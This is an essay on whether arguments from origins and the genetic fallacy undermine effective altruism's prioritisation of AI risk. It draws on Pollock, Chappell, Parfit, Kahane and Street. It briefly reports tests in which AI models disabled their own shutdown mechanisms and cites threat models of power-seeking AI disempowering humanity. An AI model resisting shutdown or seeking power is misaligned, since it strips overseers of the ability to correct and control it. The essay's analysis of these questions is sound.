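# Debunking arguments, the genetic fallacy and effective altruism's focus on AI risk

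## The AI priority and the argument from its origins

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find out what helps others most, and then do it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of its main organisations, says it encourages people to "combine compassion and care with evidence and reason" (quoted in a hostile piece, *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz 2026). Many effective altruists believe that reducing the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI deserves a top share of altruistic effort. This report calls that belief the AI priority. Some critics argue that the movement inherited it from a few early members who were already convinced, and that anyone who learns this should trust the belief less. Others reply that the critics commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a claim's origin as settling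 whether the claim is true. The Trump administration has also attacked EA for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

### How effective altruists compare problems

Cause prioritization means ranking problems by how much good extra work or money spent on each would do. According to *Doing Prioritization Better*, most of the key EA organisations worked within three broad areas as of 2025: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks, which include AI. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of the movement, explains the usual three-part method for comparing them in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*. Scale is how many people a problem affects, how badly and for how long. Neglectedness is how little work others do on it, which matters because the first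 people to work on a problem usually make the easiest gains. Solvability, or tractability, is how much progress extra effort would produce.

A quantitative version, in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, defines the three so that they multiply to the figure a donor wants:

good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving the whole problem) × (share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra dollar)

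The last term measures neglectedness. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and, on the same page's figures, under $100 million on fighting factory farming. An extra million dollars raises spending on factory farming by more than 1% and spending on global health by about 0.0003%. Because the gaps are this large, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times more, and adds the scores instead of multiplying.

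AI does well by this method, at least in the hands of the people who use it most. 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, as it explains in *Loss of control*, its guide to the danger that humans lose control of AI systems. Opinion in the wider movement is more divided. In a 2024 survey with about 1,850 responses, which Pedersen and Moss analysed in *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*, 35% of respondents called AI risks a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty, and the two causes tied for first place on average rating. People who described themselves as highly engaged in EA rated AI higher than less engaged people did. (That pattern fits the story that exposure to the arguments persuades people, and it fits equally well the story that exposure to the community does.)

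Coefficient Giving, the large EA-aligned funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. But in July 2026 it also announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which finds and funds cost-effective global health charities, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. So the AI priority is a belief that AI risk should rank at or near the top among causes, and even its largest backer does not treat it as a reason to abandon the others.

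### Four claims inside the AI priority

The priority is a conjunction. Somebody who holds it on the usual grounds accepts all of these:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, with a probability that is more than trivial.
2. Extra work can reduce that probability.
3. The people whom the catastrophe would affect, including people not yet born, carry a given moral weight.
4. The resulting good beats what the same work or money would do elsewhere.

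The first claim is about technology and the institutions that build it. It is itself a bundle. 80,000 Hours splits its case for working on loss of control into five steps, and four of them serve this one claim: people will probably build AI systems with long-term goals, such systems may be inclined to seek power, they could succeed in disempowering humanity, and people might build them without enough safeguards anyway. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who led a team at that funder investigating the beliefs behind its choice of causes, recalls an early summary of the hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Someone could accept the first three and reject the last. Estimates of the risk differ enormously even among people who have read the same argument closely. When Carlsmith asked a selection of researchers to review a report on power-seeking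 AI in 2021, they put the chance of existential catastrophe from it by 2070 at anything from 0.00002% to more than 77%. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.)

Whether extra work helps is a separate question, because a danger can be real even if nobody can reduce it. 80,000 Hours reports that most respondents to a 2023 survey of AI researchers thought alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) was harder than other problems in AI. Some people think progress is virtually impossible without stopping AI development altogether. How much extra work helps also depends on how many people and how much money the field already has. 80,000 Hours counted about 300 people working on catastrophic AI risks in 2022 and now estimates a few thousand. Coefficient Giving's commitments will have grown about sixfold in two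 years, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists a similar increase at Longview Philanthropy, from $60 million in 2025 to an expected $350 million in 2026. If spending across the whole field grew sixfold, then regardless of anyone's early convictions, AI's neglectedness score would fall by about a point and a half, and an extra dollar would do roughly a sixth as much as before, other things equal.

The third claim is ethical. 80,000 Hours takes the longtermist view that effects on the far future matter greatly to what we should do now. In its scoring table, cutting the risk of extinction by 1% gets the same score as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours describes such exchange rates as its own judgement calls, says they are very sensitive to people's values, and concedes that the reasoning behind them is hard to make explicit. A reader who gives future people little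 weight would set a different rate, but might still prioritise AI. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts, in expectation, to some 80 million deaths, and one commenter on the EA survey argued that we don't need to appeal to people born a century from now to worry about a danger expected within ten years. The two views are correlated in practice, though. Pedersen and Moss found that respondents who rated AI highly assigned almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes.

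The last claim depends as much on the case for working on global health and factory farming as on the case for working on AI. In *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*, 80,000 Hours calls its focus on AI a significant bet and accepts that factory farming or global health might be more promising if AI development plateaus or the risks prove lower than it thinks.

An origin story can cast doubt on one of these claims without affecting the others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first people to worry about AI had absorbed their sense of the odds from science fiction. That would be a reason to re-examine the probability, but not the moral weight of future people. Suppose instead that they had all studied with one philosopher who taught that future lives count equally with present ones. That would call the moral weight into question, but it would not weaken a member's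 case if it rests on people alive today.

If someone cuts their probability of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 1%, the expected value of preventing it falls roughly tenfold. Whether AI then drops below the next cause on the list depends on how far ahead it was. 80,000 Hours thinks even a 1% chance of extinction is worth taking very seriously, but a risk can meet that standard without being the top priority.

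### The argument in premises

A genealogy is an account of the causes by which a person or group came to hold a belief. A debunking argument uses a genealogy to argue that the belief is unjustified, or less well supported than its holders suppose. Aimed at the AI priority, it runs:

1. A few founders' prior convictions explain why effective altruists hold the AI priority.
2. Those convictions did not track the truth.
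3. Anyone who learns that a belief comes from convictions that did not track the truth should hold it with less confidence, unless they have other support for it.
4. So effective altruists without such support should have less confidence in the AI priority.

Critics often leave the third premise unstated, and with it the exception at the end.

Premise 1 is the historical claim that AI's priority reflects a founder effect, a lasting influence of a group's first members on its views. The record is open to dispute. For the argument to work, the founders' conviction must be the reason later members still believe, for instance through deference (adopting a view because others hold it, without assessing the reasons oneself) or through the choice of whom to recruit. It isn't enough that certain people raised the subject first, since that is true of any subject. If the founders merely pointed newcomers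 towards arguments that the newcomers then checked and found good, their influence explains why the movement first considered AI but not why it continued to focus on it.

Premise 2 concerns the founders' own reasons. A conviction tracks the truth, roughly, if the person would probably have believed something else had the facts been different. An off-track process forms beliefs without this sensitivity. Typical examples involve irrelevant influences, such as upbringing or social circle, which can cause a belief without bearing on whether it is true. Premise 2 can be false while premise 1 is true, since a field may owe its consensus to one person who happened to read the evidence early and well. Premise 2 is also easier to apply to some of the four claims than to others. Evidence about AI systems could in principle have corrected a mistaken probability, but it is much less clear what would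 have corrected a mistaken moral weight.

Premise 3 is the philosophical one, and it is where the charge of genetic fallacy lands.

Not all arguments from origins are debunking arguments. In *Whose Safety?*, a November paper on the neglect of anti-Black racism in AI safety research, Silva and Oduro (2026) follow earlier critics in tracing the field's intellectual lineage to eugenics. They use that lineage to explain what the field leaves out rather than to show that the danger is unreal.

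### False, unjustified or less certain

People who press the argument from origins, and people who resist it, often run together three conclusions.

The boldest conclusion is that the AI priority is false, meaning that AI does not deserve a top share of altruistic effort. To show this, a critic needs evidence about AI, what safety work achieves, or the alternatives. A second conclusion is that the priority is unjustified, meaning that its supporters lack good enough reasons for it. An unjustified belief can still be true, like a correct guess, and a belief can be unjustified for one person but justified for another who has studied the question. The third conclusion, the one in the numbered argument, is only that the priority deserves less confidence. Someone whose confidence drops from 80% to 60% has fully accepted this conclusion and may go on donating exactly as before.

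In epistemology, a defeater is information that weakens or removes the justification for a belief. The term covers both of the milder conclusions, since defeat, as the philosopher McGrath notes, includes partial as well as total loss of support. The standard division of defeaters comes from John Pollock. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) starts from a reason P that ordinarily supports a conclusion Q. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny Q. An undercutting defeater challenges the connection between P and Q by giving a reason to doubt that P would be true only if Q were.

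The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates undercutting with a visitor to a factory who sees red-looking widgets on the assembly line and concludes that they are red. The superintendent then mentions that red lamps are shining on the line to show up hairline cracks. White widgets would look red under those lamps too, so the visitor has lost the reason for thinking the widgets are red without gaining a reason to think they are another colour. If the superintendent had said "we paint them all white", that would have been a rebutting defeater.

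The argument from origins, if it works, is an undercutter. Here P is the fact that a movement devoted to careful comparison ranks AI at or near the top of its priorities, and Q is the claim that AI belongs there. Premises 1 and 2 together give a reason to think the movement would have ranked AI there whether or not it belonged there, but they give no evidence that AI is safe.

Even so, undercutting can leave a belief looking improbable. Suppose the visitor knew beforehand that only one widget in ten is red. Once the lamps make looking at the widget uninformative, the visitor should return to that estimate and think the widget is probably not red, even though nobody has offered evidence against it. Similarly, few problems can be among the most important in the world, so the claim that a particular problem is one of them is improbable at the outset and needs considerable support. A critic can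 therefore legitimately argue that such a claim is probably wrong because the reasons for it have been undercut, but must estimate how probable it was without those reasons and show that all of them have been undercut.

That second condition is hard to meet, because an undercutter removes only the support that came through the faulty channel. The visitor can carry a widget to the window and look again. Similarly, some of the evidence on AI that 80,000 Hours now cites did not exist when the movement was young, such as controlled tests in which models disabled their own shutdown mechanisms to finish a task. A member who has studied those tests and thought about how far they generalise has grounds that the founders' biography does not directly undermine. A member who believes in the AI priority because respected people in the movement do is like a visitor who has seen the widgets only under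 the lamps, and for that member the truth of premises 1 and 2 would matter a great deal.

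## The view that only the arguments matter

Someone who thinks AI risk should be a priority can answer the argument from origins without disputing its history. The biographies of the people who first raised the subject don't change what AI systems will do or what safety work achieves. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) gives the example of a cat on a mat. If the cat is there, the belief that it is there is true, whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether perception or a blow to the head caused it. Likewise, an argument is sound if it is valid and has true premises, whoever makes it.

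On this view, a critic should name the premise that is false or the step that fails. The genealogy doesn't help the critic, whether or not they can find such a flaw.

### Discovery and justification

Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, credits the term "genetic fallacy" to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who used it in a 1934 logic textbook. Mortimer Adler had already complained of a "fallacy of genetic interpretation" in a 1926 book review. Cohen and Nagel warned against two errors. One was to assume that whatever is logically simpler must have come earlier, as early modern writers did when they worked out what the first humans "must have" done to found language or government. The other was to suppose that the history of a science or institution can replace an analysis of its logical structure.

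The term has since broadened to cover beliefs of all kinds. Scalambrino's *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines the mistake as advocating a conclusion based solely on origin. A critic who says that the AI priority is false just because its founders read science fiction plainly commits the fallacy. But the careful form of the argument from origins concludes only that effective altruists without other support for the priority should be less confident in it, so calling the argument a genetic fallacy isn't enough to dismiss it.

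Hans Reichenbach supplied the distinction that usually backs up the charge. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, which is how somebody came to think of a theory, from the context of justification, which is what supports it. According to Srinivasan, the motive was apparently political. The Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", Reichenbach's among them, and Reichenbach wrote the book in Istanbul after losing a post in Berlin in 1933. It is hard to think of a clearer case of judging ideas by where they came from. (Srinivasan adds that if Reichenbach was right, this piece of history has no philosophical interest.)

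Word on Fire's *C.S. Lewis, Atheism, and the Genetic Fallacy* (2023) retells the stock example of the chemist August Kekulé, who got the idea that the benzene molecule is a ring from a dream about a snake eating its own tail. Dreams are a very unreliable way to learn about molecules, but this one only supplied a hypothesis, which chemists then tested. Anyone who doubts the ring today has to explain away the results of those tests, and the idea's origin in a dream doesn't help them do that.

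A defender of the focus on AI risk can treat its early history in the same way. If the first people to worry about AI got the idea from novels, that belongs to discovery, and a critic still has to find a flaw in the justification that 80,000 Hours now publishes. The comparison with benzene is generous, though, because benzene's structure is firmly established, while the case for prioritizing AI risk is still disputed.

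### Explaining an error before showing one

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, thought that attacking the origins of beliefs had become a vice of the age, and he named it "Bulverism" in an essay of that title (1941, expanded in 1944). In the essay, the young Ezekiel Bulver hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) recounts Bulver's conclusion that nobody needs to refute an opponent, because it is enough to assume that the opponent is wrong and then explain the error.

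Lewis objects to explaining why someone is wrong before showing that they are wrong. Suppose someone does their accounts and concludes that they have a large bank balance, but a friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend can settle the question only by checking the sum, not by studying the account holder's psychology. The psychology is worth studying only if the sum is wrong, because it may then help explain the mistake. By this standard, a critic who opens with the temperament or reading habits of EA's founders is explaining an error before showing that there is one.

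The essay also raises two questions for Freudians and Marxists, who traced belief in God to childish wishes or economic interests: whether all thoughts are tainted at the source or only some, and whether the taint makes a thought untrue. If all thoughts are tainted and the taint makes them untrue, then Freudianism and Marxism are untrue along with theology. If a tainted thought can still be true, then theology may be true despite its source.

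This dilemma is effective against a critic who condemns every belief that has a psychological cause, but much less effective against one who condemns only some. Such a critic might accept beliefs formed by checking evidence, reject those absorbed from friends, and hold that too many effective altruists absorbed the AI priority from friends. The dilemma also omits the possibility that a taint removes a belief's support without making the belief untrue, as the red lamps did in the widget factory. The bank balance is a convenient example because there are figures to check. If nobody could see the accounts, the account holder's known weakness for wishful thinking would be some of the only evidence a stranger had.

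### The argument that debunking proves too much

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher, offers a more ambitious defence. Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, was responding to Derek Parfit, whose *On What Matters* defends moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Chappell and Parfit agree that moral truths cause nothing. A cat on a mat reflects light into somebody's eye, but the badness of pain has no comparable way of producing the belief that pain is bad. Chappell's argument builds on this:

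1. Moral truths, and philosophical truths generally, have no causal effects.
2. So every philosophical belief has a full causal explanation, in terms of evolution, upbringing, culture and so on, that never mentions whether the belief is true.
3. If an explanation of that kind were enough to undermine a belief, it would undermine every philosophical belief, including the belief that pain is bad.
4. It is more reasonable to reject that standard than to give up all those beliefs.
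5. So the causal origins of a philosophical belief do not undermine it in themselves, and we have to assess the belief on its merits.

Parfit conceded more than this to the sceptics. He accepted that if evolution had produced most of our normative beliefs (beliefs about what is good, right or rational), that would count strongly against our ability to recognise normative truths. He then argued at length that evolution had not produced them. Chappell finds this puzzling because, if evolution didn't cause the beliefs, some other natural cause did, and the moral truth plays no part in that explanation either.

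Parfit later complained that the same beliefs would have evolved "whether or not they were true". In a blog post, *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell replies that no moral belief could pass this test. If, impossibly, pain stopped being bad while everything in nature stayed the same, everyone would still believe it was bad, because the badness of pain causes nothing.

The critics' premise is that the founders' convictions did not track the truth. If tracking the truth means that the founders would have believed something else had the moral facts been different, then nobody's moral convictions track the truth, including the critics'. A critic could use a looser standard, such as whether the founders' way of forming moral views was reliable, but it is hard to call a moral outlook unreliable without relying on some moral views of one's own.

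The philosopher Sharon Street argues the opposite using a lottery analogy. People could hold any number of internally consistent moral outlooks, and natural causes gave us ours. She therefore compares a realist who believes that ours is roughly right to someone who insists, against the odds, that they have won the New York Lottery. Chappell replies that lottery tickets have equal chances because of how the draw works, but no draw selected the moral truth, so we have no reason to start by giving "pain is good" the same odds as "pain is bad".

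Chappell instead recommends wide reflective equilibrium, which means comparing each belief with everything else one believes and resolving conflicts in whatever way seems most plausible overall. Chappell admits that this is circular and won't persuade a committed sceptic. But nobody can justify a belief to someone who questions everything, and most of us aren't troubled by lacking a neutral argument against a person who takes each sunrise as evidence that the sun won't rise tomorrow.

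Srinivasan adds that debunking arguments risk undermining themselves. The principles people accept about when a belief is justified also depend on their culture, their history and where they studied philosophy. If contingent origins undermine beliefs, they undermine the debunker's own principle. Srinivasan notes that this doesn't make the debunker's conclusion false, but it leaves the debunker with little to offer anyone who doubts that conclusion.

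The main weakness of Chappell's argument, when applied to the AI priority, is that its first step is false for most of the subject matter, because facts about AI systems have effects. If a training method tends to produce models that resist shutdown, researchers can observe the resistance and form beliefs because of it. A future catastrophe can't cause present beliefs, but present conditions can cause both, just as a low-pressure system can cause both today's forecast and tomorrow's rain. Klement considers it sound to reason that a belief's history supports it if the belief results from a fact that makes it likely to be true. Some empirical beliefs have histories that include the relevant facts and others don't, so a critic can demand such a history without condemning all belief.

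### Parfit's hypnotist

Parfit also answered Chappell with a thought experiment in which we discover that a hypnotist gave us one of our beliefs. The hypnotist flipped a coin to decide whether we would believe, for example, that incest between siblings is wrong or that it is not wrong. Parfit thinks that once we know this, we can't justifiably assume that the belief is true.

Chappell agrees that we can't just assume the belief is true, but thinks we couldn't do so before we heard about the hypnotist either. In both cases we need to examine it in light of everything else we believe. We may find no basis for it, or we may find one in the consequences of such relationships. Whether a good justification exists doesn't depend on the hypnotist, so in Chappell's view it is Parfit who commits the genetic fallacy.

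This view is right about some believers. Suppose someone has worked out an argument from the likely harm to families, and the hypnotist tampered only with the belief itself. Discovering the hypnosis does not weaken the argument.

But many people who think sibling incest is wrong don't have such an argument. It just seems wrong to them. Before the discovery, this gave their belief some support even by Chappell's standards, since *Knowing What Matters* recommends "default trust" in our normative beliefs. The discovery removes that support, because a coin gives opposite answers equally often and so would be right half the time whatever the truth about incest is. We can work this out without taking a side on incest.

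The "proves too much" argument doesn't defend the belief that the hypnotist implanted. It shows that a causal story can't undermine a moral belief merely by leaving out the moral truth, because every such story leaves it out. But the hypnotist's story also includes a method we know to be random, and nobody can show the same about evolution or upbringing in general. Reflective equilibrium also counts against the belief, since the beliefs we are supposed to bring into agreement now include "a coin toss put this in my head". Chappell also distinguishes being lucky to have acquired a rational psychology, which is harmless, from having a psychology that was lucky to get things right, which may be undermining. A hypnotised believer who happens to be correct seems to have the second kind of luck.

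So I think Parfit is right about whether the discovery matters, and Chappell is right that the next step is to look for reasons, not to adopt the opposite belief.

One commenter on Chappell's post raised a harder version, in which the same story applies to all of our normative beliefs at once and leaves nothing to check them against. Chappell replied that a demand to defend everything simultaneously is excessively sceptical. That seems fair, but the dispute about AI doesn't require doubting all our normative beliefs at once. An EA member who comes to doubt one moral weight can still test it against the rest of morality. EA's founders also didn't choose their views at random. But as in the hypnotist case, people whose only support for a claim is that it seems right can lose some of that support when they learn why it seems right.

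### What defenders of the charge concede

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so he would have benefited from an unqualified defence of the genetic fallacy charge. But in *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2008) says it seems strange at first sight to call criticism of a belief's origins a fallacy. He gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves we trust because we understand the program that produced them, even though we can't search the game tree ourselves. He still considers reasoning from origins formally a fallacy, because a belief's original cause is not the same as all the evidence now known for and against it. Kekulé's dream, for example, stopped mattering once the experimental evidence was clear-cut. Where there is no such evidence, he thinks people do need to consider where their ideas came from.

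A little arithmetic shows why. If the two kinds of support are independent, then

final odds = starting odds × strength of the evidence one can check × strength of the source's word

where "strength" is how many times likelier that support would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Learning that the source is worthless sets the last factor to 1. Take a claim that starts at 5% and a source whose word, if trustworthy, has a strength of 5. With checkable evidence of strength 1,000, discrediting the source lowers the probability from 99.6% to 98.1%. With checkable evidence of strength 5, it lowers the probability from 57% to 21%. (The figures are only illustrative.)

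Yudkowsky also warns that people change their minds less often than they think. Once they have an idea, they tend to find support for it everywhere, and when they try to reconsider it they often just rehearse old arguments. This makes it harder to separate how someone came to a belief from whether the belief is justified. An effective altruist who first heard about AI risk from a founder may have already accepted the conclusion before checking the arguments. Yudkowsky advises doubting everything that grew from a discredited source, without assuming that the opposite is true. He also advises being suspicious of attacks on a belief's origins when one already dislikes the belief, and says that technical arguments take priority where they exist.

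The philosopher of science Maarten Boudry goes further in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), arguing that a belief's origins are irrelevant only when it has rock-solid independent justification, and that most beliefs people argue about lack it. He agrees that some attacks on origins are worthless. The tobacco industry liked to point out that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, but the evidence that smoking kills doesn't depend on the Nazis. Boudry's condition seems slightly too strong, because a bad origin doesn't weaken independent evidence, even when that evidence falls well short of proof. But he is right that few contested beliefs are as secure as the link between smoking and cancer.

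Klement concedes that a belief's origin can count in its favour if a reliable process produced it, such as looking at a nearby object in good light. Klement also holds that a belief's origin can rarely show that it is false, because the process behind it would have to be wrong more often than right. Even a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time.

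Klement also defends a kind of attack on a belief's origins that looks much like the genetic fallacy. If somebody argues that a belief must be true because its truth best explains why so many people hold it, a critic may offer a better explanation, even an unflattering one such as wishful thinking or pressure to conform. Defenders of the AI priority sometimes invite this reply by arguing that effective altruists compare causes carefully and keep arriving at AI, so that is probably where careful comparison leads. This argument relies on an explanation of why people hold the belief, so a critic who answers that early members recruited people like themselves is disputing one of its premises.

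People who think they rely only on arguments may also be relying on how their beliefs were formed. Klement imagines a mathematician who has finished an intricate proof of a surprising theorem. The proof doesn't appeal to anyone's psychology, but the mathematician's confidence in it depends partly on a record of getting proofs right, and should fall if the mathematician was working under great stress or pressure to publish. The case for prioritizing AI risk is long, informal and much harder to check than a proof, so people who find it convincing are trusting their own judgment at least as much as the mathematician is.

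### The four claims

The claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is empirical, so Chappell's argument doesn't protect it from debunking, but the distinction between discovery and justification does. Anyone can read the tests in which models disabled their own shutdown mechanisms, and it makes no difference who first imagined such behaviour. But the tests don't yield a probability of catastrophe, and the reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed enormously about that probability after reading the same argument. The evidence isn't as clear-cut as the evidence on benzene. If a member's estimate is 10% because the people around them say so, it matters where those people got the number.

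There is less evidence to inspect for the claim that extra work reduces the risk. Researchers can measure whether a technique changes how current models behave, but it is much harder to measure how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe involving later models. Most donors therefore have to trust people in the field. Saying that the experts think this work is worthwhile appeals to what people believe, and by Klement's reasoning a critic may ask why they believe it.

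Chappell's argument applies most fully to the moral weight of future people. It is no objection to that weight that members picked it up in a philosophy seminar, because people who care mainly about the present also picked up their view somewhere. To do damage, a critic would have to show that a member has nothing behind the weight except a sense that it is right, and that this sense came from something that the member would recognise as no guide to morality. (Whether argument can settle such weightings at all is a further dispute.)

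The claim that AI should take priority over the alternatives is the one most like Lewis's bank balance, because 80,000 Hours publishes its formula and scoring table, and a sceptic can redo the arithmetic without knowing anything about EA's history. But redoing the arithmetic won't show whether 80,000 Hours has given extinction risk the right weight relative to years of healthy life.

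## The view that an unreliable origin removes justification

People criticised beliefs by their origins long before anyone named the genetic fallacy. The early Greek philosopher Xenophanes noticed that his countrymen gave their gods human clothes, voices and bodies. He said that if horses and cattle could paint, they would paint gods shaped like themselves. Srinivasan points out that this doesn't prove the Greeks wrong, because the gods might really look human. It still seems to damage Greek theology. She says this is because the belief came from narcissism, and nobody has an independent reason to expect narcissism to produce true beliefs about gods. Her own belief that she is in a lecture hall has a better origin, since it came from seeing the hall.

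Richard Joyce, a philosopher who has used evolution to argue for moral scepticism, invented a cleaner case, quoted in McBrayer's *The Epistemology of Genealogies* (2018). One pill makes people believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo, and another makes them believe that he lost. You have always believed that he lost, and then you discover that somebody once slipped you the "lost" pill. Joyce thinks this should obviously undermine your belief. The belief is true, and the discovery is no evidence that Napoleon won. But the pill would have made you just as sure if he had won, so your confidence is no longer a reason to think he lost, and you need to look the battle up.

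McBrayer concludes that there is no such thing as a genetic fallacy. If you know that 90% of the marbles in an urn are white and you draw one without looking, you can infer that it is probably white. McBrayer thinks you can learn just as much about a belief from its source.

Facts about a belief's source can sometimes both remove its justification and give evidence that it is false. Suppose a driver believes that the tank is full because the fuel gauge reads full. If someone has cut the wire behind the gauge, the reading is not evidence of how much fuel is in the tank. But if the factory fitted the float wrongly, so that an empty tank reads full and a full tank reads empty, the driver should conclude that the tank is empty. To show from its history alone that the belief in prioritizing AI risk is false, a critic would need similar evidence that the belief's source tends to produce false beliefs.

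### Kahane's schema

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the form that such arguments share:

- Causal premise: X explains why S believes that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
- Conclusion: S's belief that p is unjustified.

Flipping a coin to decide what to believe is an off-track process, but an off-track process doesn't have to be random. Kahane's other example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. The argument from origins has the same form, with the founders' convictions as the off-track source of the belief.

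Showing that a belief has some cause unrelated to its truth is not enough to establish the causal premise, because every belief has such causes. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this is no objection to relativity. Kahane says the argument works only if the off-track influence leaves no room for processes that do track the truth.

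Kahane illustrates the difficulty with a speculation about Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Some people have suggested that the disease explains his views on alienation. If it only drew his attention to a subject on which he had good reasons for his views, it doesn't undermine them. It also doesn't undermine them if it produced the views but he kept holding them because of good reasons he found later. The disease does matter if it also determined which reasons he found convincing, because then he was rationalising. We can similarly ask whether an effective altruist who heard about AI risk from friends and read the arguments afterwards would have accepted equally speculative arguments for a conclusion that their friends disliked.

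McBrayer instead holds that learning where a belief came from can't undercut it if the source was never part of the evidence. Someone may think that incest is wrong because it seems wrong on reflection, and then learn that they first picked up the belief from their mother. Her testimony was not their reason, so the discovery doesn't take a reason away. If her moral views are mostly false, though, McBrayer thinks the discovery is some evidence that this one is false too. His view about undercutting seems right unless the mother's teaching is also what makes incest seem wrong on reflection, in which case the discovery does affect their evidence. Likewise, the founders of a movement can bring up a topic and also affect which assumptions later members find natural.

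Kahane anticipates the reply that good reasons for the belief might exist anyway, and answers that whether a belief is justified is a separate question from whether it could be. In ethics, people often run out of reasons and rely on intuition. If someone debunks the intuition, Kahane sees little point in looking for another justification, since we normally look for one because we already have some reason to think the belief is true. Believers will find this less comfortable than Chappell's advice to re-examine the merits. But it has limited force against the AI priority, because a member who no longer trusts the movement's consensus can still read the published arguments.

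One of Kahane's examples is about how selection can produce agreement. Most philosophers think that Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that supplies whatever pleasant experiences a person wants, refutes the view that only pleasure is good for us. Tim Mulgan pointed out that many undergraduates find it unconvincing, and that few of them are likely to become professional philosophers. The professional consensus is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. If people who find the case for AI risk weak tend to leave EA, agreement among those who stay is also weaker evidence than it appears.

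### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The most ambitious debunking arguments target all of our values at once. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from the premise that natural selection has tremendously influenced what people value. People in most times and places think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have run off cliffs, attacked their young and left few descendants. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they should kill other men's children, and the mothers might not resent them for it. Street thinks the influence was mostly indirect. Selection shaped basic motivations, some of them shared with chimpanzees, and those motivations shaped the judgements we now make on reflection.

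Street asks realists how the evaluative truths they believe in are related to these evolutionary pressures.

If the realist says that there is no relation between evolution's influence on our values and the truth about what is valuable, then our values could be right only by an extraordinary fluke. Thousands of years of reflection wouldn't solve this problem, because people can only test a value against their other values. If evolution distorted nearly all of them, those tests are unreliable too.

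A realist could instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who could perceive evaluative truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis with a better rival. On the rival "adaptive link" account, thinking that a child's hunger is a reason to feed the child works like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. It got our ancestors to act in ways that helped spread their genes, and would have done so whether or not there were evaluative truths to perceive. Street considers this account simpler, clearer and better at explaining why we have these values and not others. Some realists still defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail.

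Street concludes that realism is wrong and that value depends on our attitudes, not that nothing matters, while Joyce keeps the realist reading of moral claims and becomes a sceptic about them. Debunkers often miss a consequence that Kahane draws, which is that if no truth about value exists apart from our attitudes, our attitudes can't have failed to match it. Evolutionary debunking is therefore little threat to an effective altruist who thinks that the moral weight of future people depends on what people would value after careful reflection. The same reply can't defend the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, because how AI systems will behave does not depend on what anyone values.

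### Explanations that leave out the truth

Kahane relies on an intuitive understanding of "off track", and philosophers have proposed several tests to make it precise. Gilbert Harman described a person who sees children set fire to a cat and immediately judges that this is wrong. To explain the judgement, we need to assume that the children really did this, but we don't seem to need to assume that it really is wrong, because the person's psychology explains the rest. In *Genealogy of Belief*, a handout for an Oxford class, Srinivasan (2015) turns this into the principle that a belief loses its justification when the believer learns that the best explanation of it doesn't involve its being true.

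Some moral realists reply that moral facts do cause moral beliefs. Others reply that not all explanations are causal. For example, geometry explains why a two-inch square won't fit inside a circle two inches across. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* similarly suggests that a purely causal account of ethical beliefs may leave something out, as a purely causal account of competent mathematical beliefs would.

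Taken literally, the principle also fails for forecasts, because future events don't explain present beliefs. The obvious fix is to let the explanation include present facts that make the forecast likely. For AI risk, we would then check whether the best explanation of members' beliefs includes facts about AI systems and the companies that build them, or only facts about the members.

### Beliefs that people would hold anyway

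Another test is whether a belief is sensitive. *Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras 2019) defines a belief that p as sensitive if, had p been false, the believer would not still have believed it using the same method. Joyce has argued that moral beliefs fail this test because natural selection would have disposed humans to make moral judgements even in a world without any moral requirements.

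The words "using the same method" are there because of a case from Nozick. A grandmother sees her grandson and judges that he is well. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her that he was fine, so she would still have believed that he was well. But she clearly knows that he is well, because she can see him. If she had relied on his parents' story, she would have been using a different method, so what she would have believed then doesn't count against her knowledge.

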